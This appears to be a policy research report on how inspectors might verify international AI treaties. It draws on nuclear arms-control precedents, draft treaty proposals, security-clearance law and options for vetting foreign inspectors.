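Inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START involved rival states and real weapons. The two sides made 145 INF inspections in the first 60 days, starting in July 1988. START I let each side make up to 28 inspections a year: 15 to check data or suspicious sites, ten to count warheads, and three at sites that were no longer supposed to hold treaty-limited weapons. New START allowed fewer, and the US State Department put the total for both sides at 328 before inspections stopped in 2020.

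The warhead counts brought inspectors closest to a weapon's secrets. The crew removed the missile's nose cone out of the inspectors' sight and covered the warheads before the count. The inspectors could learn how many warheads the missile carried and get a rough upper limit on their size, but the covers hid the warheads' exact shape and surface.

START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and the inspected state had to show only that the missile carried no more than that number. If the treaty assigned ten warheads to a missile that carried eight, the inspectors did not need to learn the exact number. New START counted the warheads actually on the missile, so it required covers that let inspectors distinguish each warhead.

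In 2005 the State Department complained that Russian covers, and the way crews fitted them, had sometimes prevented American inspectors from confirming warhead counts under START. Russia may have been protecting a design or hiding extra warheads, and the inspectors could not tell which. Under New START, the two sides reduced this problem by agreeing on clearer rules for the covers.

Neither government seems to have published an account of the secrets it lost or gained through these inspections. That is only weak evidence that the losses were small, because a government may not know what the other side's inspectors noticed, and one whose inspectors learned something valuable would have good reason not to reveal it.

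The governments' behaviour is somewhat better evidence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that they began with intermediate-range missiles and later extended inspections to the more important long-range ones. By 2010, when they signed New START, both had more than twenty years of experience with each other's inspectors and knew about any losses of secrets their own security services had detected. They would probably not have continued if inspectors had been learning warhead designs. But they may have accepted smaller losses because they valued the inspections, which also taught each side about the other.

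### Choosing people or limiting what they see

In the US–Russian inspections, limits on what inspectors could see probably protected more secrets than the selection of inspectors did. The FBI checked the backgrounds of proposed Soviet inspectors, and START I limited changes to the inspector list partly to keep this work manageable. But the treaty did not let the United States reject an inspector merely because the FBI suspected him of spying. The checks could still help escorts decide whom to watch most closely.

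The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* explains why negotiators accepted this. They worried less about inspectors than about resident monitors, because inspectors had shorter stays and less freedom to move around. American officials therefore relied on these limits to contain people they might not trust.

In both FT-34 and the Black Sea visit, what the visitors could learn depended mainly on which instruments and measurements the hosts allowed. UNSCOM is a partial exception, because the inspectors' ties to governments mattered more there.

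The choice of inspectors matters more when they have to see the secret to do their job. Britain and the United States could work together on real warheads because each had authorised the other to receive that information. Their specialists could not have studied a warhead's radiation in detail without learning something about the warhead, however it was covered.

Missile inspectors rarely needed to see secret warhead designs, because the treaties mostly limited the number of warheads. Warheads are large enough to count under a cover that hides their design. If a treaty had limited the design instead, the cover would also have hidden the evidence inspectors needed.

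## What do proposals for AI treaties say about inspectors, and what do critics reply?

No treaty yet lets foreign inspectors into an AI company or laboratory. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026), a much smaller step than admitting each other's inspectors. Researchers have considered going much further. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how far the two countries could cooperate on checking each other's AI commitments.

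The proposals cover chips in much more detail than inspectors. They differ on who should employ the inspectors and how much the inspectors should see, and most don't cover nationality limits, escorts or objections to inspectors.

### Who would inspect?

The most detailed drafts come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone. One draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban large training runs and research that makes AI more capable, and create an international agency to enforce the bans. Article IX would let the agency's staff interview researchers and work as auditors inside high-risk organisations.

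*Article X* would require a majority of the agency's fifteen-member Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection. The accused state would then have 24 hours to open the site. The inspectors would be agency officials, and both the accused state and the accuser would have to approve them. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

A fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives much of this work to the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. They would conduct the interviews and supply the embedded auditors. They would also be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which could order a challenge inspection only by consensus, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of itself.

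Inspectors would have to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and report only what was relevant, but the treaty's technical body would have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it received, including the inspectors' reports. This is close to one party inspecting another, with an international office as intermediary. A third country would be at a particular disadvantage, because American and Chinese auditors could work in its laboratories while it had no equivalent right to send auditors to theirs.

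Scher and colleagues think the two powers would insist on checking compliance for themselves. They are probably right, which is a good reason not to rely on a neutral agency alone. But letting them do so gives up most of the confidentiality a treaty body offers, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

Both drafts omit most of the chemical convention's rules for choosing inspectors. They don't say whether a state needs a reason to reject an inspector, how long it has to decide, or how many inspectors it must accept. The accuser's right to approve the team is new, since the Director-General chooses the team under the chemical convention. Neither draft stops the accuser from insisting on its own citizens, whom the convention excludes.

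The drafts have no general rule on escorts either. The closest provision, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. MIRI's earlier study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), instead recommends neutral settings and guarantees of safety, which would probably make staff more candid.

MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of that study describes in-person inspection as the option that needs the least new technology. Inspectors would count chips, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras. The *Summary* compares this arrangement to START but does not discuss who would choose or accompany the inspectors, or whether their nationality would matter.

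### What sixty years of treaties can show

A research event organised by Uppsala University in Sweden in April 2026 looked at who had carried out inspections under past treaties. For *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, dating from 1959 to 2015. A mechanism is one provision for checking compliance, so a treaty can have several.

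In 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other. In agreements with more members, about half of the mechanisms worked this way and the rest relied on an international body. International bodies ran about a fifth of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that allowed challenges. They would be expected to run about three of those 13 if the type of inspector were unrelated to whether a mechanism allowed challenges.

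These counts show what negotiators have been willing to sign. A treaty between only the US and China that used neutral inspectors would be unusual, and a treaty with many members would have plenty of precedents for an international inspectorate. But the figure of 58 out of 61 is mostly unsurprising, because two governments that want to inspect each other hardly need an organisation in between.

The counts don't measure which inspectors caught more violations or kept more secrets. The database counts a challenge mechanism even if nobody has used it, and nobody used the Chemical Weapons Convention's mechanism in its first 25 years. The 99 mechanisms are not independent choices, because negotiators copy earlier treaties, as New START's negotiators did with START I. The database also leaves out talks that failed because the two sides could not agree on inspectors, and those may be the most relevant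 cases for AI.

Researchers have drawn different advice from the same database of treaties. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories and prepare an international inspectorate for later. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, counts 33 treaties in the data instead of 31. They think bilateral arrangements would be insufficient and want a new inspectorate built for a treaty with many members. The data can't settle this disagreement, which depends mainly on which countries would join.

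Andersson Sundén and colleagues also raise the problem of pay, which the treaty drafts neglect. They put an OPCW or IAEA inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency could struggle to hire people who would recognise a disguised training run. Those it did hire could earn several times as much by joining a company they had inspected, or one of its competitors.

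### Do inspectors need to see the secrets?

The most optimistic view of inspections comes from *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. In it, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that an inspector walking through a data centre would be very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive. The inspector would see the building's layout, the hardware and how it is connected, which are the things the visit is meant to check. They point out that inspectors under the INF Treaty worked at more sensitive sites.

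Scale is a bigger concern in these proposals, because inspectors could not regularly examine millions of AI chips one by one. They could instead check a data centre's hardware at the outset, return after maintenance or a challenge, and make random visits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an international AI agency, would narrow inspections further to protect trade secrets. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters, and might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring.

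Random checks can work well against large violations. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its owner has disabled the monitoring on 1,000 of them. Inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. If the owner had disabled it on only 100, the chance would fall to 26 percent. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise a tampered chip, which may be the hardest part.

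Harack and colleagues probably understate what a visit reveals. Hardware and wiring can show how quickly a country could expand its computing and where the bottlenecks are, and a military planner would like to know both. Even plant tours exposed secrets in the American field test of 1967. However, an inspector walking through a data centre would see few of the ideas that make an AI model better.

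They recommend keeping military hardware and other sensitive assets away from AI infrastructure where possible, so that inspecting one does not reveal the other. For some tasks, they also envision "assessors" who would examine code, data or models inside tightly controlled facilities. Their section on inspectors leaves the details of inspectors' rights to future agreements and does not discuss objections, nationality limits or escorts.

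*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", which would let inspectors see almost everything. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Inspectors from the United States and China would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies, where they could read but not change internal messages, work logs and code. Most companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the monitoring system exists. Inspectors could use AI to search the records for violations. Choussat and Khoja do not discuss who could reject an inspector, whether nationality would matter within each team, or whether inspectors would have escorts.

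The two proposals differ so much partly because they would verify different rules. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors mainly need to know how many chips there are and how heavily they are used, whereas a ban on using AI to automate AI research requires someone to understand what the researchers are doing. Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors confirm that permitted training used only approved methods. An inspector can't recognise a forbidden new method without seeing it, and that method is the kind of algorithmic secret a rival would want.

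Model weights raise the same difficulty. The draft that accompanies the book would let the agency demand copies of models that took between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations to train. The draft would also ban larger training runs, so the agency would not receive new models above that size. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. The weights at risk would therefore belong to models trained with fairly modest amounts of computation. Demanding copies would be harder under a treaty that allowed frontier development to continue.

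### The case against letting them in

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should reject AI arms control altogether. Dodge is a researcher at a conservative American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They expect American courts and companies to enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party ensures that Chinese developers can ignore it. They add that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips.

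They also argue that, under past treaties, a government willing to cheat learned more about the controlled weapons than an honest one did. They do not give an example involving inspectors, but this could easily happen with AI. An honest American laboratory would show its real research to Chinese inspectors, who would go home remembering ideas their country could use immediately. Meanwhile, a dishonest Chinese laboratory would show American inspectors a declared site and do its best work elsewhere. Even if both sides were honest, the country with better research would reveal more than it learned.

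Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in roughly four cases. The disclosure makes it reasonable to fear that China would misuse inspections, though it doesn't prove that it would. Some supporters of inspections share this fear. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists Chinese espionage among three concerns that could keep China out of an international AI agency.

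Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are leaking anyway. Employees change companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and a foreign government can bribe staff or hack their computers. This is true, but it is a weak defence of whole-lab inspection, because an inspector could legally search years of records with AI, whereas a spy gets fragments and risks arrest. The records could also help hackers break in. And the reply mainly concerns companies' trade secrets, which a government may be more willing to risk for a treaty than the secrets of a classified military program.

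A better answer to the espionage argument is to limit the treaty to things inspectors can check without learning research secrets, though a dishonest party could still work somewhere else.

### Would a rival cheat behind the safeguards?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspectors could not catch a determined cheat, because the same model can draft a legal brief and, hours later, a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. They conclude that computing time, model weights, engineering talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". They say that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they then edited it.

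The argument works well against rules on how people use AI, but less well against limits on training, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on chips, including those already sold, which would be pointless if governments could not keep track of chips. They acknowledge that some chips evade the existing controls. Singapore, for example, charged three men in 2025 with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

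Smuggling is also a problem for inspectors, who can count only the chips they know about. Choussat and Khoja propose comparing manufacturers' sales records with the chips each side declared, then using satellite images and electricity data to look for undeclared chips. This is more promising than searching for a hidden chemical laboratory because chip production is concentrated in a few companies. But it may miss a small group developing a better algorithm on ordinary computers, a danger that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Harack and colleagues also warn that it is much easier for a state to show what a declared team is doing than to show that no secret team exists.

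In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest combining checks so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. They describe six that they call "largely independent": security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

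Using several detection methods helps much more if they fail independently. Suppose that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a secret project. If their failures were unrelated, there would be an 87.5 percent chance that at least one would succeed. But a government could weaken all three at once by hiring only loyal people, so the real chance could be much lower. Harack and colleagues expect a cheating state to do this, or to keep inspectors away from anyone who had seen a violation.

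Neither Dodge and Hochberg nor these replies show whether China would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg rely mainly on China's record in trade and on violations by Germany and the Soviet Union. The United States would also have reasons to cheat if it thought that a short lead in AI could become permanent. Inspections are useful because neither country can rule out cheating by the other.

### Can devices replace people?

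If a device could confirm that a data centre complied with the rules, the inspected state would not have to admit foreigners to its research offices. Harack and colleagues propose installing verification hardware in data centres and building a separate, jointly checked data centre for confidential tests. But they judge that states could not reliably verify rules on data-centre computing today, and think that developing the ability to do so would take a few years of serious work.

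Choussat and Khoja see no need to wait, because human inspectors could start with the companies' existing systems. Baker and colleagues agree that measures that rely on people need the least preparation. They warn that states could probably get around the technical checks until engineers solve several problems, such as making the equipment tamper-proof. Many of the devices did not yet exist when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025.

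Better devices would also create new work for inspectors, who would have to check that each device is genuine when it arrives and that nobody has altered it since. New START's inspectors did this with the other side's satellite receivers. The advantage is that such an inspector needs to understand the device and not the research. But a monitoring device can also be used to spy, as UNSCOM's equipment was in Iraq, so Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet any device that reads traffic between chips.

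Some judgements are too complicated to make from power-meter readings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system could examine secret material and report only a harmless conclusion, and estimates that such a system would take one to four years to develop. The system would be an information barrier that could read code, and it might let a treaty regulate research methods without revealing them to a rival. But both governments would have to trust that nobody had trained the system to overlook violations or to hide secrets in its answers.

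### How much doubt can a government accept?

Even a good system of inspections will miss some violations. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026), a professor at Canada's Western University, thinks that engineers cannot decide how many are too many. Daley's example is the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it could tolerate, not on the science. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

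Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without having to stop any. Because it would aim to avoid surprises, the agreement would need much less access than a ban on research. But he accepts that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to sign. This supports Dodge and Hochberg's point that a treaty would be more attractive to the country that is behind.

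He also thinks that fear of spying and doubt about compliance can reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI can make this worse because it can extract more from the same records. For example, a log of when chips were busy might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A state must also consider what future systems could learn from data it hands over today.

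Daley wants to slow this cycle with monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what they collected, kept and passed on. He admits that no one knows whether this can work against a hostile government. He also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating before negotiating positions become fixed. A panel that both sides trusted, or that had security clearances, would run the secret tests and publish its conclusions, including what remains uncertain.

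Dodge and Hochberg would tolerate little doubt about compliance, since they expect China to exploit any agreement. Daley's approach is more useful to a negotiator because it starts from how large a violation the inspectors must be able to find, and how soon. If 1,000 hidden chips could not change the balance between two countries, inspectors would not need to be able to find them. But the number of chips that could safely be missed would shrink over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,200 in four years. Access that was adequate when the treaty was signed could soon be too little, and the inspectors would have to ask for more.

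## Could a foreign inspector be cleared to examine a classified AI program?

A state worried about spying could admit only inspectors with a security clearance, so that it could investigate them in advance and punish them for a leak. But American law rarely allows a foreigner even a limited form of clearance, and a Chinese official would fail several of the conditions for it. It is more promising to use the separate rules that let the United States show particular secrets to foreigners it hasn't cleared, including IAEA inspectors.

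### What a clearance requires

A clearance starts with an investigation. Someone who needs a clearance to work for an American defence contractor gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. A government agency then decides whether the person is eligible. The industrial security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations also require the person to sign a non-disclosure agreement before seeing anything classified.

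A cleared person can read classified information only if she also needs it for her work, a requirement that a government briefing booklet hosted by The Black Vault calls "need-to-know". The government that owns the secrets normally decides who needs them. But an inspector can't do her job if the people she is checking choose which files are relevant, so a treaty would have to settle that question beforehand.

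The non-disclosure agreement makes it easier for the government to sue or discipline someone who leaks, and espionage laws allow it to prosecute. In 1985 an American judge ruled that the country's espionage laws cover what foreigners do abroad. The defendant was Alfred Zehe, an East German physicist whom the FBI had arrested at a conference in Boston. Zehe pleaded guilty, but within months the United States handed him over in a spy exchange. A government can punish a foreign inspector only if it can catch her and she has no immunity, and even then a rival government may bargain for her release.

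### How American law treats foreigners

President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) is the basis for American rules on access to secrets. It generally reserves clearances for citizens, but section 2.6 lets an agency give limited access to a foreign employee with special expertise. The agency must be able to investigate the last ten years of the employee's life, and it can't share anything classified above the level the United States is willing to release to the employee's country.

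For contractors' staff, this exception takes the form of a limited access authorisation. The eCFR rules allow one only in "rare circumstances", when someone with unusual skills is urgently needed for a specific government contract and no suitable American is readily available. The authorisation never covers Top Secret information, intelligence, secret communications systems, secrets supplied by another government, or Restricted Data, the legal category that includes nuclear weapon designs. Foreigners also can't get the temporary access that Americans sometimes receive while an investigation continues.

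A Defense Department security checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025) also requires that the person not represent a foreign government or any other entity. This excludes every inspector sent by one treaty party to inspect another, and probably inspectors from treaty bodies.

Suppose China nominated an engineer who had spent her career in Shenzhen. She would represent a foreign government, and American investigators couldn't check her last ten years without help from Chinese officials. The United States would probably not have approved the information for release to China. If the program belonged to an intelligence agency, the authorisation wouldn't cover it anyway.

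Separate rules govern what the United States reveals to other governments. Under its National Disclosure Policy, officials may share classified military information only if they conclude that the recipient will protect it about as well as the United States does, and expect the United States to gain at least as much as it gives away. The United States has security agreements with dozens of friendly countries, each of which promises to protect American secrets and not to pass them on without permission. When an official from one of these countries visits a classified site, his government confirms his clearance, and American officials decide what to show him.

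The closest precedent for an AI inspector is a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, *Access by representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (IAEA). It requires a civilian nuclear plant to let an IAEA inspector see classified information relevant to her inspection. She needs a written disclosure authorisation from the NRC that identifies her as the IAEA's representative, but the rule doesn't require an American clearance. If the authorisation allows it, she can take copies of classified documents, which the plant must mark for release to the IAEA. For five years, the plant keeps a record of each document it released and the kinds of documents she saw.

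Under this approach, an inspector's access depends on whether an agreement entitles her to the information, not on whether the United States trusts her. It also lets her pass the documents to her employer, which an ordinary non-disclosure agreement would forbid. But the rule applies to civilian plants that the United States has voluntarily opened to safeguards, and it excludes Restricted Data, so it is weak evidence that the government would do the same at a military AI laboratory.

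An AI treaty would also need its own rule allowing access to classified material, because the NRC tells plants to keep such material from participants in other agreements unless those agreements specifically allow access. A president could probably write most of that rule without Congress, since executive orders govern most classified information. Restricted Data is an exception because an act of Congress protects it, which would matter if a laboratory had trained a model on warhead designs.

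### British and Chinese law

Britain has no general ban on clearing foreigners, although it reserves some posts for its own citizens. It normally expects about five years' residence before it clears someone for regular access to Secret information, and ten for Top Secret. Few visiting inspectors would meet that requirement. Like the United States, Britain can accept an ally's confirmation that a visitor has a clearance.

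Under Britain's National Security Act 2023, anyone who discloses protected information for a foreign power in order to harm the country can be imprisoned for life, even if they do it abroad. A party-on-party inspector works for a foreign power by definition. Britain would have to make clear that submitting her official report was not a crime, or she might reasonably be afraid to write it.

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, recognises that organisations may employ foreigners who need to know state secrets, but leaves the procedure to separate regulations. The previous version required official approval and a secrecy agreement. Chinese staff with access to secrets must have good "political quality" and need permission to travel abroad. For a period after they leave the job, the state can restrict where they work and whether they may leave the country. An American inspector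 could hardly accept a clearance on those terms, since she would have to go home to report.

A foreign inspector would also have to worry about what the host country counts as a secret. In 2010 a Chinese court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the purchase of a database on China's oil industry. According to his supporters, the authorities classified the database only after he had bought it. A treaty inspector would have immunity for official acts, but she might still want a list of protected subjects before she arrived.

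### What is publicly known about classified AI

Governments use and test advanced AI on secret networks but reveal little about how. In September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It had also begun to use frontier models tuned for the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the military's close relationship with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, drawing on contracts that the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

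The government also keeps its standards for testing models secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, requires agencies to develop a classified way to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

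Officials finished the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. The White House was also working with AI companies on secret safety measures, according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before release when companies agree. There seems to be no comparable public account of classified testing in China.

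An international treaty couldn't rely on a threshold that only one party knows. Negotiators would need a shared measure, such as the amount of computation used in training, before inspectors had anything to check. They would also have to agree whether a model adapted for military use counts as a new model or as a copy of one that inspectors have already examined.

Much of what a rival would want is unclassified. Model weights and algorithmic secrets usually belong to companies, which protect them as trade secrets, so the laws that punish leaks of classified information may not apply. The government can restrict foreign access in other ways. In June 2026 it told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic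 took both models offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

That order concerned the use of finished models, which reveals much less than access to their weights or training code. If the government was willing to cut off every foreigner from a commercial product, a foreign inspector would need explicit permission to examine how a company had built it. A treaty would therefore have to address export controls and trade secrets as well as clearances.

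### Five ways to arrange access

Governments could divide the work of vetting and inspecting in at least five ways.

| Arrangement | Who vets the inspectors | What they see | What the two sides must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies recognise each other's clearances | The inspectors' own government | Secrets the inspected state agrees to release | The inspected state relies on its ally's vetting |
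| Named treaty inspectors get limited clearance | The inspected state | Specified secrets relevant to the treaty | The inspected state relies on their silence, the other side on fair vetting |
| Uncleared inspectors work under managed access | No one clears them, though the inspected state may object to them | Hardware, records and results with secrets removed | The other side relies on the covers and devices |
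| A third state supplies inspectors | The third state, with objections from both sides | Whatever both sides will show a neutral | Both sides rely on the third state |
| The inspected state uses its own cleared experts | The inspected state | Everything, while foreigners watch the procedure | The other side relies on its rival's experts |

Allies already accept each other's security clearances for visits to secret sites. The eCFR rules for contractors working with NATO secrets let a citizen of another NATO country get access for a specific NATO contract if their own government supplies a clearance certificate. The host then doesn't have to repeat an investigation that the visitor's government is much better placed to carry out.

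But recognising a clearance doesn't oblige an ally to share anything. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the United States had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. By 11 October the administration had reversed its decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

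The dispute was about who would test commercial models first, so British clearances wouldn't have settled it. It also ended in less than three weeks, which suggests the alliance was strong enough to withstand it. If the two countries want to inspect each other's classified programs, they should agree in advance on what each will release and when, instead of negotiating over every new model.

Limited clearance for named inspectors is more useful when they work for a treaty body. Under an arrangement modelled on the NRC rule, the inspected state would authorise each inspector to see specified information, and the treaty body would protect the copies. No such body exists for AI. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers a much less sensitive measure, in which developers would give a central authority confidential lists of the chips, servers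 and networking equipment in their data centres. Krawec rates even this as hard to achieve at present because no authority has the power to demand the lists.

Uncleared inspectors have to rely on evidence that doesn't expose the secret, which worked well for some nuclear questions. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI has no equivalent physical test for whether a system will behave dangerously. Researchers can examine some of a model's internal workings, but experts don't yet agree on methods that would settle a treaty dispute.

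That objection matters less for a limit on hardware, but even counting chips may reveal a military secret. Harack and colleagues warn that armed forces may not want a rival to know where all their chips are, because the rival could use the locations to plan an attack. They suggest monitoring hardware in ways that hide its exact position. This would protect the chips better than vetting would, because even a trustworthy inspector can be forced or tricked into revealing a location.

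Inspectors from a third state would not report to either rival, but both rivals would have to agree on who counts as neutral. This proved difficult under the armistice that ended the Korean War in 1953. The American-led command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to watch for forbidden reinforcements, and the other side nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The command later accused the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors of spying and of helping the North evade the rules, and in 1956 it stopped the inspections in the South.

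Several of the countries with the most AI expertise outside the United States and China are American allies, which China might consider partisan. A less aligned country might lack experts or the means to protect what they learned. Using inspectors from a neutral country also exposes the secrets to one more country, and the inspected state might need a new security agreement with that country. Neutral inspectors seem best suited to narrow questions that a few specialists can answer at a single, well-guarded site.

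The last option, which reveals the least to foreigners, is for the inspected state's own experts to examine the program and certify that it complied, while foreign observers check that the experts follow the agreed procedure. But the foreign government would have to believe people who work for its rival. In the American field test of 1967, inspectors who relied on the hosts' laboratory missed nearly all the deceptions.

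American officials have a similar credibility problem at home. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order because the NSA director both helps set the secret standard for AI models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, act as independent assessors, while cleared officials still make the final decision. These centres might reassure Congress, but China would have little reason to think them independent of the American government.

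Foreign observers could test the experts by planting invented violations among the projects they review. If the observers planted five and the experts had a 50 percent chance of ignoring each one, the chance that the experts would report all five would be only about 3 percent, so the observers would probably notice a problem. But outsiders would find it hard to invent a convincing secret project without knowing what the real ones look like. If the inspected state could recognise the planted cases, its experts could report those and ignore the real violations.

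### An inspector who depends on the inspected state

Vetting a foreign inspector gives the inspected state personal information about her. The American questionnaire asks about debts, foreign relatives and past drug use, all of which could help an intelligence service recruit or blackmail her. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. Asking American inspectors to give the Chinese government the same information about themselves would be an odd response to the fear of Chinese spying.

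The inspector's own government would probably object as well. A Chinese official who had passed an American investigation might be asked at home why the Americans had approved of her. Governments could avoid part of this problem by asking only for the basic identifying details that START I required. Those are enough for a government to search its own files without asking about debts or mental health.

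A clearance also places the inspector under a lasting legal duty of secrecy to the inspected state. An American non-disclosure agreement binds the signer indefinitely unless the government releases them. On paper, this is stronger than the OPCW's secrecy agreement, which lasts for five years after employment. The threat of prosecution might stop an inspector from selling secrets to a company, especially if she hoped to work or travel in the country again, but it would do much less to stop a spy whose own government was ready to protect her.

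This threat could therefore affect honest inspectors most. An inspector who found a secret, forbidden training run would have to decide whether she could report it without breaking the agreement. If she guessed wrong, she might never be able to visit the country safely again. American rules forbid officials to classify information to hide violations of the law, but she couldn't rely on the officials she was accusing to apply that rule against themselves. The treaty would have to state that she may report any evidence of a violation, whatever its classification, to a named recipient.

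The inspected state could also refuse or withdraw the clearance. The US Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to one, and American courts rarely question the government's judgement. Even if a treaty protected an inspector's designation, she could not examine the program without a clearance. A government could withdraw a clearance to remove an inspector who asked good questions. Iran may have had this motive when it withdrew the designations of IAEA specialists, but withdrawing a clearance would be easier to excuse.

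### A joint panel or a closed list?

One possible remedy is a joint vetting panel, with a member from each side and a chair acceptable to both. The panel could keep the inspector's personal file and give the inspected state only enough information to search its own records. If the state objected, the panel would hear the evidence in secret and decide whether to exclude the inspector.

Some governments have accepted something similar for UN sanctions on individuals linked to al-Qaeda. They have agreed to give confidential information to an independent Ombudsperson who reviews requests to be removed from the sanctions list. But these cases concern people whom governments want to restrict. It would be harder to persuade a government to show secret evidence to a panel that might then let a suspected spy into its laboratory.

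The panel could allow the state a few unexplained refusals for such cases, but the state would have to justify any others to the panel. The limit on unexplained refusals would have to apply separately to each kind of expert. Suppose the other side nominates 60 inspectors, six of whom can understand training code, and the state may refuse 20 without explanation. It could exclude all six, leaving the team unable to do its work. If it could refuse only a third of each group, at least four of the six would remain.

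A panel would not fully solve the problem, because someone would still have to vet its members, and it could not force guards to admit an inspector. But two governments could more easily agree on three panel members than on 60 inspectors. If one government ignored the panel, the other would also see the refusal, whereas it might not see a quiet decision about a clearance.

The other remedy is to allow refusals only on a closed list of grounds, as New START did. Negotiators might add recent work for a competing company to that list. New START's parties could accept that suspicion of spying alone was not a ground for refusal, because inspectors saw only covered warheads. But no government is likely to let people it suspects of spying read its classified training code.

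A closed list is therefore more realistic for uncleared inspectors who count chips, and a panel is more realistic for the few people who need to see secrets. Under START I, a state could refuse resident monitors freely before they arrived but could remove them later only for a specific reason. A treaty could also apply this rule to the people who need to see secrets.

### Allies can do this, but rivals mostly can't

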